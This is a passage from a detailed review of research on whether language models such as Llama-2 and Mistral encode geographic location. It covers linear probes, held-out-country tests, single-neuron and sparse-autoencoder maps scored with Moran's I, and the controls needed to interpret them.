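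They scored these small probes with R² and with the Spearman rank correlation, which measures only how well the probe orders places from south to north or from west to east. As they increased k, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They concluded that location accounts for enough of the variation in the activations to appear among the first dozen components, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. Two or three components were not enough because several of the first ones separated kinds of place.

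However, a rank correlation can be high even when a probe recovers very little geography. A probe might only sort places into three equally large groups, western, middle and eastern, and treat all places in a group as tied. The groups would still account for eight-ninths of the variance in the true ranks, giving a rank correlation of √(8/9), or about 0.94. A few components that distinguish continents could therefore produce a high score for longitude.

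The test is more convincing as a check on memorisation. When Barenholtz kept 300 components of Llama-2-7B's activations instead of all 4,096 numbers, R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and to 0.87 for longitude, so surplus weights in the probe can explain only a small part of the accuracy.

### Could the probe be adding up countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the objection that their probe might only be adding up country features, which they expected Llama-2 to have. Let f<sub>c</sub> be the direction for country c and lat<sub>c</sub> the latitude of its centre. Training could then produce the following latitude probe:

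w = Σ lat<sub>c</sub> f<sub>c</sub>

A probe that detects only which country a place is in puts every Italian town at the centre of Italy, and it learns how the countries are arranged only from its training data. This objection is serious because such a map scores so well. Barenholtz later found that a predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

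To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark removed all places in one country from the training data, trained a new probe and had it locate the missing places. They repeated this for each country, and did the same with US states and New York boroughs.

If each country had a completely separate direction, a probe trained without Italy would put every Italian town at the same default point, such as the average position of the training places. No training place would activate the Italian direction, so the penalty on large weights would keep the weight for that direction at zero. Any movement from the default point towards the real Italy has to come from something that Italian places have in common with places elsewhere.

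They scored the results by proximity error, the share of predicted points that are closer to a place's true position than its own prediction is. In the toy example with four European cities, the probe put Rome 460 km too far north. Rome's proximity error is nevertheless 0, because the points predicted for Oslo, Madrid and Warsaw are all farther from Rome than that. If the test had also included several hundred Italian towns, many of their predicted points would have been closer to Rome, and its error would have been higher. The measure is therefore strict where places are dense and lenient where they are sparse. In this table, "normal" refers to the usual random split:

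| Model | World, normal | Country held out | US, normal | State held out | New York, normal | Borough held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.319 | 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Placing points at random gives an error of 0.5. On a map with 8,000 predicted points, an error of 0.071 means that about 570 of them are closer to a place's true position than its own prediction. Holding out a country raises the error on the world map to 0.164, or about 1,300 points, which is more than double but still well below chance. In New York, holding out a borough raises the error almost to chance. The largest model does no better than the middle one on held-out countries, although its R² is higher, so its advantage may be mainly that it encodes more places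 in countries that were not held out.

Chance is also an easy standard to beat. A probe that put every missing town at the average position of the training places would contain no information about the missing country, but it would score well for countries near that average. The error of this default guess would have been a better comparison than 0.5.

When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the countries left out of the probe's training tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong position. They inferred that the probe reads features the model has and memorises only the conversion into human coordinates. They called this evidence weak because the model could instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that do not follow national borders.

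Such a hierarchy would produce the same plots. Suppose that the model has one feature for Africa and a separate one for each African country, and that the probe's training data leave out Kenya. The probe learns to associate the Africa feature with the average position of the other African countries, so it puts every Kenyan town there. That point lies in the right direction from the centre of the world map, but it is wrong by the distance between Kenya and the middle of Africa. The model in this example represents each town's continent and country, but not its position. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, so that the probes could not learn from neighbouring countries, they did worse than guessing the average.

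### Cities, lakes and buildings

Similarly, the model might keep the latitude of cities in one direction and the latitude of lakes in another, and a probe trained on both could add the two together. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving out one kind of place at a time, except for kinds that made up most of a dataset, such as populated places in the world dataset.

For Llama-2-70B, the average proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world dataset, from 0.173 to 0.203 in the United States and from 0.266 to 0.322 in New York. These increases are smaller than those for missing countries or boroughs, so the probes mostly carry over from one kind of place to another. The model appears to encode a lake's location in much the same way as a city's. The similarity could still come from a shared country feature, since Lake Como and Turin are both in Italy.

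### Space neurons

A probe can find a direction that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use by searching Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's. If a neuron's input weights point in nearly the same direction as a latitude probe, the neuron computes nearly the same sum as the probe, although it never received a coordinate in training.

Gurnee and Tegmark used cosine similarity to find the neurons whose weights most closely matched the directions learned by their probes. When they multiplied the recorded activations by these neurons' weights, the results varied with the true positions of cities, landmarks and every other kind of place in the datasets. They called these "space neurons" and found similar "time neurons" for dates. In their view, a trained probe gives an approximate upper limit on how well the model represents location and a single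 neuron gives a lower limit, because the model probably spreads the information over many neurons.

If the probe is a sum of country directions, a search for neurons with similar weights may find ones that respond to a group of countries, or to something those countries share, rather than to latitude or longitude. The plots alone are not enough to distinguish a neuron for latitude from a neuron for the tropics.

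A revised version of the work also reports the effect of disabling single neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark ran Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about places and about recent art and entertainment, then ran it again with one neuron's activation fixed at zero. They listed the ten points in the text where the loss increased most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token.

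Without neuron 7,573 in layer 20, the model became worse at predicting text about climate. At seven of the ten points, it had to predict a code from the Köppen system, which classifies climates by letters, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna and "Am" for tropical monsoon. At the other three, it had to predict a month or a temperature. In the worst case, the loss rose by 2.1, so the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its original value.

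Without neuron 7,423 in the same layer, the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe". The next word was "Europe" at five of the ten points, including one in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. At two others, it was "Western" or "Southern", probably followed by "Europe". In the worst case, the probability of the correct word fell to about a seventh of its original value.

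These two neurons do affect the model's output, which the probes alone could not show. But the affected sentences suggest regions and climates more than positions. In six of the seven sentences about Köppen codes, the word "tropical" appears before the code, so the model could complete them by associating "tropical savanna" with "Aw", without using the place's location. The other neuron seems to help identify places as being in a large region, Europe. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten worst-affected points for each neuron, and no results for randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to say how specific the damage is.

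In a stronger experiment, they set the activation of a time neuron, neuron 3,610 in layer 19, to a range of values while the model predicted the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. Changing the activation was enough to change the predicted decade in all three cases. They compared this neuron with nine others from the same layer. They report no such experiment for a space neuron. A comparable result for places would be a neuron that moves the model's answer steadily from one end of a continent to the other as its activation increases. *More than Correlation* and later studies examined whether changing a place's internal representation changes the model's answers.

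### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that Llama-2 uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points at each scale, rather than storing latitude and longitude as such. They expected larger models to have more reference points, finer scales (down to neighbourhoods within cities) and more accurate weights.

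Novara, for example, lies about three-fifths of the way from Turin to Milan. The model might represent it as the sum of 0.4 times a Turin direction, 0.6 times a Milan direction, and coarser directions for northern Italy and Europe. A probe that has learned the longitudes of Turin (7.7° E) and Milan (9.2° E) would then put Novara at 0.4 × 7.7 + 0.6 × 9.2, or 8.6° E, which is correct.

The mesh encodes position only if its weights can take intermediate values. If each weight is either one or zero, the mesh is a list of memberships, with more levels than a list of countries. Novara, for example, would be listed as in Europe, in Italy and in Piedmont. The held-out-country results are compatible with both interpretations. Gurnee and Tegmark proposed using sparse autoencoders to look for the reference points. They also proposed comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training,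 which might show whether it first learns separate memberships and later arranges them into a coherent geometry.

### Early criticism

The map and the claim that Llama-2 had learned a "literal" model of the world drew a great deal of attention in 2023. In *Muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the numbers but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that the published map puts many North American cities far out in the Atlantic, and that Louwerse and Zwaan, as well as Konkol and colleagues, had already recovered geography from text by simpler means. Dallas and Austin often occur in sentences about Texas, and in his view a correlation arising this way is no substitute for a map.

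Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model for the distance between two cities, one of which the probe has put in the Atlantic. If the answer does not follow from the misplaced position, the model isn't using the map. Davis was confident that it would not follow. Gurnee and Tegmark had found in preliminary experiments that their models had trouble answering even basic questions about spatial relations without working through several steps. But a failed test would not settle the matter completely, because the probe is only an approximation and the misplaced city could be its error instead of the model's.

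Davis also complained that the map shows longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180, with no sign that the two ends meet. This is a fair description of the probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark trained to predict longitude as a number in that range, but it leaves open how the model represents longitude.

In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) asked how much a successful probe shows about the network it reads from. They took the coordinates of places in ten leading football nations from the same dataset, added noise, mixed in many columns of random numbers and passed the result through a small untrained network. A ridge regression on the network's activations still produced a rough map of the world. Since the network had learned nothing, the map shows only that location was present in the input and was still recoverable after passing through random weights.

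The comparison with Llama-2 is limited because the untrained network received the coordinates themselves, with noise typically no larger than about five degrees, whereas Llama-2 received a name. A name contains some geographic information, as the result at layer 0 shows, but the probe becomes considerably more accurate over the following layers, and random weights would probably not produce that improvement. Altmeyer and colleagues also make a stronger point about Llama-2's training text, which included Wikipedia and very probably geographic coordinates, either directly or through closely related facts. The model may have learned some positions from that information, so its map need not come entirely from the way people talk about places. They also note that the revised version of the Llama-2 work makes more cautious claims.

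### Repeats on newer models

The basic result has held up in other models. Barenholtz tested Pythia-2.8B as well as Llama-2-7B on the same places, and got an R² of 0.74 for Pythia across all the test places. Godey and colleagues used the same data and split to compare models of many sizes. Feuerstein and colleagues used the same dataset for their longitude test. In another experiment, they found that embeddings of whole Wikipedia articles located places better than embeddings of the names alone.

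jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He trained one probe for latitude and longitude and another for a point in three dimensions, which removes the break in longitude at the 180° line. The average distance between the predicted and true points, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. The activations therefore fit a globe about as readily as a flat map, and Davis's complaint about longitude does not count against the model. Before training, jacob_drori had removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name the country they were in. This deals with a problem that Gurnee and Tegmark had acknowledged, namely that their data include places the model does not know. It also means that knowledge of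 countries could account for much of the accuracy, as every remaining place was one whose country the model knew.

A study confined to one country avoids that problem. Decoupes and Guille (*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the 1,000 most populous municipalities of mainland France. They trained ridge regressions on the last-layer activations at the last token of each name, using 100 municipalities for training and the other 900 for testing. A feature for France has the same value for all 1,000, so a probe has to rely on finer information to tell them apart, such as the region a town is in.

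With parameters stored at the usual 16 bits, probe accuracy tended to increase with model size, from 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, Decoupes and Guille found that the prompt mattered: the probes did much better when the name appeared in a question about the town's location than when it stood alone. A question that asked for coordinates usually worked best, especially in French, though Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was an exception. The choice of layer may explain the disagreement. The last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, and a request for coordinates makes location relevant to that prediction. The middle layers, which Gurnee and Tegmark relied on, may contain the location whatever the prompt.

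Many models come in a base version, trained only on text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. In the Llama family, probes were more accurate on the base versions. The Mistral and Qwen families showed no significant difference except in the first release of Mistral-7B, and later releases gradually closed that gap. Decoupes and Guille suggest that the extra training in Llama may leave the geographic information in place but make it less linear, or may erase some of it in favour of conversational skills. They propose trying nonlinear probes, which should recover the lost accuracy if the first explanation is right.

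Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Reducing the parameters to 4 bits made the probes less accurate in every case tested. The largest Llama and Qwen models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, fit on the available hardware only at 4 bits, and they did no better than models of 7 or 14 billion parameters at 16 bits. Researchers who compare models of different sizes therefore need to keep the precision the same, or they may mistake an effect of compression for an effect of size.

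Decoupes and Guille compare the models with one another but not with a simple baseline, such as guessing the centre of France for every town. Their results rank the models but don't show how much of the layout of France any of them contains.

They also asked the models to write out coordinates, and the best one, a Mistral base model with 24 billion parameters, was wrong by 87 km on average. Most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters gave usable answers only in their instruction-following versions, so they used probes for the small base models. Some Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign that marks western longitudes. This reflected the west of France across the Greenwich meridian, and of the towns this moved, those nearest the tip of Brittany ended up farthest east. Brest, at 4.5° W, would land at 4.5° E, close to the longitude of Lyon. Such a model has the number of degrees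 right, so a map drawn from its written answers would understate what it has learned about Brest's location.

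## Colouring maps with the activity of single neurons and features

Part of a probe's map may come from the coordinates it was trained on. De Sabbata and colleagues instead coloured maps with the activation of one neuron at a time, without fitting anything to coordinates, and measured whether neighbouring places had similar activations. The idea comes from what the geographer Waldo Tobler called the first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant things. If a language model stored information about places independently of their location, a neuron's activations for neighbouring place names should not be correlated.

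That hypothesis is easy to reject, because anything neighbouring places share can produce a correlation, such as a climate, a dialect or, in this experiment, a region name in the prompt.

### Places, prompts and averages

The places come from three areas with broadly similar populations: 6,294 in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy, and 4,090 in New York State, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Each prompt gives the place followed by its region, as in "Loughborough, England" or "Otranto, Lecce". Italy has a little over a hundred provinces, so each province name covers about 90 places on average, while just four region names cover all 6,294 places in the UK.

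De Sabbata and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B. For each place, they took 4,096 activations from each of layers 7, 15 and 31 and averaged each one over the whole prompt. This gives 12,288 numbers per place, each of which can be used to colour a map.

Averaging over tokens has two side effects. Mistral processes text from left to right, so the region name affects the data only through its own tokens, which the average includes. The average also depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Bangor, Wales" into four tokens and "Bangor, Northern Ireland" into five, and a neuron has an activation of 6 at the comma and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 1.5 for the Welsh town and 1.2 for the Northern Irish one. A map of this neuron would tend to separate Wales from Northern Ireland, even though the neuron responds only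 to punctuation.

### Moran's I

Moran's I, the usual measure of spatial autocorrelation, goes back to work that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1948. Researchers adopted it only gradually, according to r-spatial's *Measures of Spatial Autocorrelation*, an online guide. The formula is

I = (N / W) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(x<sub>j</sub> − x̄) / Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

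Here x<sub>i</sub> is the activation for place i, x̄ is the average activation and N is the number of places. The weight w<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if places i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. When two neighbours are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and raises I. When one is above and the other below, the product is negative and lowers I.

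Take six towns in a row, with adjacent towns as neighbours and activations of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

1. The average is 0.5, so three towns are 0.5 above it and three are 0.5 below.
2. There are five pairs of neighbours. Four consist of towns on the same side of the average, with a product of 0.25 each. The pair in the middle has a product of −0.25. The sum is 0.75.
3. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles the sum to 1.5 and makes W equal to 10.
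4. The squared deviations of the six towns also add up to 1.5.
5. I is therefore (6 / 10) × (1.5 / 1.5), or 0.6.

Other patterns in the same six towns give these results:

| Activations | Pattern | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Two regions | 0.6 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Steady slope | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternating | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | One isolated city | −0.28 |

Moran's I measures whether neighbouring places have similar activations, so it does not distinguish a neuron that encodes which region a place belongs to from one that encodes its position. A neuron that only separates two regions gets exactly the same score as one whose activation falls steadily from one end of the row to the other. A neuron that picks out an isolated city gets a low score, even though being a city is a geographic property.

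A random arrangement has an expected I of −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero for thousands of places. The p-value is the proportion of random arrangements of the same activations that score at least as high as the observed one. There are 20 ways of giving three of the six towns a 1, and two of them reach 0.6, so p is 0.1 and the result is not significant. With thousands of places, even a weak pattern is significant, so De Sabbata and colleagues required both p below 0.01 and an I of at least 0.3. They calculated I separately for each of the three areas. They do not specify in the published chapter which places count as neighbours, which affects every score, but the accompanying code is public.

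This single score for a whole area is the global Moran's I. The local version scores each place by multiplying its deviation from the average by the sum of its neighbours' deviations and dividing by the variance. In the row of six towns with activations of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the local scores are 1, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 1. The two towns with local scores of 0 are on either side of the border between the regions. The sum of the local scores, 6, divided by W gives the global score of 0.6. PySAL's *Exploratory Analysis of Spatial Data*, a guide to a Python library, uses local scores to sort places into hot spots (high values among high ones), cold spots (low among low) and outliers that differ from their neighbours.

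De Sabbata and colleagues calculated the local scores on all three areas together, so a whole country can appear as a hot spot merely because its average is higher than the other two.

### Maps of single neurons

Of the 12,288 neurons, 1,841 passed both thresholds, or 14.98%. De Sabbata and colleagues publish maps of four of them:

| Neuron | United Kingdom | Four US states | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
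| Layer 7, second-highest I | Very high in Northern Ireland | Very high in New York State | Rises from north to south |
| Layer 15, sixth-highest I | High in Northern Ireland | High in New York State | Rises from north to south |
| Layer 15, second-highest I | High in East Anglia and the East Midlands, lower in London, Birmingham, Liverpool and Manchester | Lower in New York City and Philadelphia | Changes gradually from north to south |
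| Layer 31, highest I | High in Northern Ireland, generally low in Great Britain | High in New York State, low in Pennsylvania | A patchwork of high and low provinces |

The prompts include the region names "New York" and "Northern Ireland", so the sharp outlines of these regions may show only that the neurons distinguish the names. The slope in Italy is more interesting, because no prompt mentions the north or south of the country. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model may encode broader regions or locations as part of the names of places and provinces. They interpret the patchwork in layer 31 as a return to local or very broad geography, but a neuron with an unrelated value for each province name would also produce a patchwork.

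The neuron with the second-highest score in layer 15 has a pattern within England, where every prompt ends in the same word. Its behaviour in cities is less certain, because the chapter's text gives lower values for the largest British cities, while the map's caption gives high values for several cities.

None of these neurons has a single recognisable meaning. Nothing obvious connects Northern Ireland, New York State and southern Italy. Gurnee and Tegmark, by contrast, chose their space neurons because the weights resembled those of a coordinate probe. A map cannot show whether a neuron affects the model's answers. The same group studied that question separately by replacing activations while the model ran.

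Three areas give 36,864 combinations of neuron and area, so at a threshold of p = 0.01 about 370 would pass by chance if no neuron had any spatial pattern. The second threshold, an I of 0.3, removes nearly all of these, because random activations over 4,000 places with five neighbours each would typically give an I of about 0.01 above or below zero. Chance therefore cannot account for the 1,841 neurons. It may account for details of the maps, because each map involves a local test for each of 20,343 places, and about 200 of these tests would be significant on a map without any pattern.

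### Superposition

De Sabbata and colleagues explain the mixed maps by superposition, the hypothesis that a neural network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that a network has only two neurons and represents three features as directions in the plane of their activations:

- Wales: (1, 0)
- Southern Italy: (−0.5, 0.87)
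- Large city: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has an activation of 1 for a Welsh village and −0.5 for both a southern Italian village and a large city elsewhere. A map of this neuron would mix all three features, but the information can still be recovered. The Welsh village has activations (1, 0). Multiplying these by the weights of each feature's direction and adding the products gives 1 for Wales and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Setting negative values to zero leaves only Wales.

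Naples has two of the features, southern Italy and large city. Their directions add up to (−1, 0), and the same calculation gives −1 for Wales and 0.5 for each of the other two features. Setting the negative value to zero leaves the two correct features at half their strength. A place with all three features would have activations (0, 0), the same as a place with none. Superposition works only if few of the features are present at once. This restriction matters little in this example because no place is in both Wales and southern Italy.

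### Training the sparse autoencoder

In the example, the three directions were known in advance. A sparse autoencoder has to find them. It consists of an encoder, which converts the activations x into a longer list of feature values z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from z:

z = TopK(ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>))

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> z + b

W<sub>enc</sub> and W<sub>dec</sub> are tables of weights, and b<sub>enc</sub> and b are constants. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. Only a few features may be active at once, which researchers hope will lead each feature to represent one recurring pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues cite a feature from earlier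 work that takes high values when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

They used the averaged activations from layer 15 and expanded them from 4,096 numbers to 32,768 features. They trained four versions, with k set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, each for 300 passes through the data, and kept the version with k = 2,048 based on its final training loss. They trained on the same 20,343 places that appear on the maps and held none out, because they were not aiming for a model that would generalise to other places.

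The training set is small for a network this large. There are more features than places, and the two weight tables contain about 268 million numbers, while the activations they must reproduce contain about 83 million. In principle, the network could have learned a separate feature for each place.

### The features that remain

Of the 32,768 features, 99.53% were zero for every place. About 154 were active for at least one place, and 67 of these passed the thresholds for spatial autocorrelation.

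De Sabbata and colleagues report that the 67 features with a clear spatial pattern make up 0.2% of all features, and take this low share as a sign that the model encodes geographic information sparsely and diffusely. The share mainly reflects the size they chose for the autoencoder. Of the 154 features that are ever active, about 44% have a clear spatial pattern, compared with 15% of the neurons. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), which examines spatial reasoning tasks, counts 3–5% of features as spatially selective, but such shares also depend on how many features the autoencoder has and how many are inactive.

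With only 154 features active across these prompts, the autoencoder compresses the 4,096 input activations into a much shorter list, although it was meant to separate more features than there are neurons. The limit of 2,048 active features per place therefore has no effect. The autoencoder may still have separated patterns that single neurons mix, but the chapter doesn't compare it with principal component analysis, which also produces a short list. It also doesn't report how much of the variation in the activations the 154 features reproduce. De Sabbata and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and suggest that such a large expansion may be unnecessary for a small dataset on one subject.

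They describe four features in detail:

- One is high in Wales, whose name is in the prompts.
- Another is very high in southern Italy and low in the rest of Italy, the UK and the four US states.
- A third is high in north-eastern Italy, especially around Venice, and in north-western England, especially around Liverpool.
- The last is high in several large cities, including New York, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, London, Manchester and Milan.

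They considered a shared history of ports and industry as an explanation for the feature that combines Venice with Liverpool, but noted that Genoa has a comparable history and the feature is not highly active there. The autoencoder may have failed to separate two unrelated patterns.

The city feature represents a kind of place rather than a location. Its inclusion among the examples is a little surprising because isolated cities lower Moran's I. The chapter doesn't give scores for individual features, so it is unclear whether this one was among the 67. It could score high enough if GeoNames lists the districts of large cities as separate places, because a district of London would then have other districts as neighbours.

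The feature for southern Italy looks the cleanest, but its label depends on which places are on the map. The data include no places in Greece, Spain or Tunisia, so a feature for the Mediterranean, or for hot and dry summers, could look much the same on this map. Running the trained encoder on prompts from other countries would help tell these possibilities apart.

### How high a region name can score

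A unit whose activation depends only on the region name can easily pass the threshold of 0.3. De Sabbata and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from the formula for I. Take the six towns with activations of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the prompts for the first three end in "Wales" and the others in "England", a unit that responds only to the word "Wales" would produce these activations and score 0.6. Longer borders do not change this much, because larger regions have a smaller share of their towns on the border. With 60 towns in a row and 30 in each region, I rises to 0.97.

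For two regions, a short formula gives the same results. If p is the share of towns in one region and c is the share of neighbouring pairs that straddle the border, then

I ≈ 1 − c / (2p(1 − p))

With two regions of equal size, Moran's I stays above 0.3 until 35% of neighbouring pairs straddle the border, a far higher share than in real regions.

The Italian data are no safer, although there are over a hundred provinces. Suppose each province is a square of ten by ten towns, and each town's neighbours are the four next to it. About one in ten pairs of neighbours then spans two provinces. If a unit has an arbitrary value for each province name, unrelated to the values of adjacent provinces, then neighbours in the same province have identical values and neighbours in different provinces are uncorrelated, so I is about 0.9. The unit would have one of the highest possible scores despite containing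 no information about where the provinces are.

A high score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and ranking neurons by score favours those that respond to region names. Patterns at a different scale from the regions in the prompts are better evidence. De Sabbata and colleagues expected the region names to produce some similarity, and they looked for patterns of this kind.

One feature is active for places in southern Italy. No prompt contains the words "southern Italy", but each one names a province. If the model associates "Lecce", "Cosenza" and "Palermo" with the south, the feature will be active across the entire southern half of the map even if the model has never come across the individual towns. The pattern across almost 10,000 coloured points may therefore depend on about a hundred province names. In that case, the map would show that the model groups southern provinces together,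 which could result from word associations as well as from a representation of position. The same applies to the neurons whose activity slopes from north to south, except that a slope requires the provinces to be roughly in order, not just divided into two groups.

The confound affects the patterns within England less, because every English prompt ends in "England". If a neuron is more active in East Anglia, or a feature is more active around Liverpool, the difference must come from the place names or the length of the prompts. But the spelling of a place name can reveal its region. For example, many villages in the East Midlands have names ending in "-by" or "-thorpe", which come from Danish settlers.

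### Controls that would settle it

*Data for "Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models"* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) provides the gazetteer data, the province names and data derived from the model. Other researchers could use these data to run several controls that the chapter does not report.

One check is to shuffle the activations among the places within each region and calculate I again. Suppose the six towns in a row belong to two regions of three towns each. For a unit whose activation depends only on the region, shuffling changes nothing, and I stays at 0.6. For the unit with a steady slope from 6 to 1, the average over all shuffles is 0.37. A unit that scores clearly higher than its shuffled versions must contain some information about location within regions. In Italy, this check would show whether the feature for the south distinguishes towns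 or only provinces.

Another control is to drop the region from the prompt. Because Mistral processes text from left to right, averaging only over the tokens of the place name would have the same effect. Some names would then be ambiguous, but removing duplicates, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, would resolve most of these cases. If southern Italy still stands out when the model receives only names such as "Otranto", the province name cannot be the reason.

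A researcher could also pair towns with the wrong province. The feature for southern Italy depends mainly on the province if it activates strongly for "Otranto, Lecce" but weakly for "Otranto, Turin", and mainly on the town if it activates strongly for both. The results are harder to interpret than those of the other tests, because the model may treat an impossible combination as an unknown place.

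### Comparisons with untrained networks

Some of the spatial pattern might appear even in a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a prompt has two tokens for the town, a comma and two tokens for the province, and an untrained network gives each token an unrelated random activation. When the activations are averaged over the prompt, half of the variation between places comes from the province name. If the provinces are again squares of ten by ten towns, I is about half of 0.9, or 0.45. A neuron in a network with random weights could therefore pass the threshold. Only 15% of Mistral's neurons passed, so the real activations must vary in ways that this simple case leaves out. Running the same prompts through a copy of Mistral with random weights would show how many of the 1,841 neurons owe their score to training.

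Non-geographic tests of language models give reason to ask for this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from a fully trained model. These scores measure how well an automatically written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active.

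*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept some of the autoencoder's own components fixed at random values and again found interpretability scores comparable to those of fully trained autoencoders. Even when each feature's activation pattern came from a fixed random projection, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with Moran's I, using vectors from AlphaEarth and Tessera rather than from a language model. These two models summarise a year of satellite observations for each 10-metre square of land. The baseline was a sparse autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed random while its encoder learned normally. On AlphaEarth, the median I was 0.22 for features from a fully trained autoencoder and 0.21 for features from the baseline.

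Correlation length, the distance at which the correlation between a feature's values falls to about 37%, also did not distinguish the trained features from the baseline. The median was 20 to 33 km for the trained features and 23 km for the baseline, compared with 1,240 km for the original dimensions of the vectors. The trained features did rebuild the original vectors more accurately. With about 16 active features for each square, full training left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the baseline. The unexplained variance is missing for the 154 features from Mistral.

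For the feature that joins Venice and Liverpool, Moran's I has a further weakness. De Sabbata and colleagues calculate it separately for Italy and the UK, so a feature with one cluster in each country can score as well as a feature with a single cluster. A measure from Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, would notice the difference. They call it geographic monosemanticity and developed it for location encoders, networks that turn coordinates into vectors and again are not language models. In the version that Benson and colleagues reproduce from the published code, each pair of places has a closeness of

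s = exp(−distance / 500 km)

and a feature's score is the average closeness of all pairs, weighted by the product of the two activations. Take a feature that is equally active at four places near Venice, roughly 50 km from one another. Every pair has a closeness of about 0.9, and so does the feature. If two of the four places are near Liverpool instead, about 1,400 km away, four of the six pairs have a closeness of only 0.06, and the score drops to 0.34.

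This measure also needs a baseline. When Benson and colleagues applied it to their satellite features, trained autoencoders scored higher on average than those with random decoders. But those with random decoders still reached 69% to 81% of the trained score on AlphaEarth and 50% to 63% on Tessera, taking the score of a feature that is equally active everywhere as zero. Sparsity alone accounts for much of the result, because a feature that is active at only a few places is likely to be active in only part of the world.

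A similar problem arises when comparing features with existing maps. Three features seemed to correspond to tropical, dry and boreal vegetation. A stricter test used features to divide forested land into groups and compared these with maps of biomes and natural vegetation. Random divisions of the same land into compact pieces of the same sizes matched the maps about as well as the feature-based groups did. In Italy, dialects, climate and income all vary gradually from north to south, so almost any compact patch in the south would match several maps, whatever produced it.

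## Controls for how often a place is named and what its name gives away

Even when a prompt contains only a place name, with no province or country, a probe can benefit from how often the training text mentions the place and how the name is spelled, as well as from the place's location.

### Two effects of frequency

A model is trained on far more sentences about Manchester than about Maroua, a city in northern Cameroon, so it has more chance to learn what distinguishes Manchester from other places. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which uneven frequencies made models worse at telling rarely mentioned places apart. When the activations contain little information about a place, ridge regression predicts something close to the average position of its training places, so its predictions for rarely mentioned places shift towards the middle of the map. This makes the map less accurate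 in some regions than in others, but it doesn't add geographic information that the model lacks.

How often a place is named can also be a clue to its location. If the activations contain a direction for how famous a place is, and most famous places are in the north, a latitude probe could gain accuracy by predicting higher latitudes for famous places, without using any information about position. Godey and colleagues found that training text mentions countries at higher latitudes more often, although the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

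Population, wealth and language all influence how often text mentions a place. In the same data, a country's population correlated at 0.52 with the number of times its name appeared. Decoupes and Guille cite an estimate that only 18.7% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, can be linked to a location, and note that it over-represents urban, prosperous and English-speaking areas. About 90% of Llama-2's training text is in English, according to *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2024). A Cameroonian town could be covered often in French-language newspapers and still hardly appear in that text.

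### Larger models and the gap between regions

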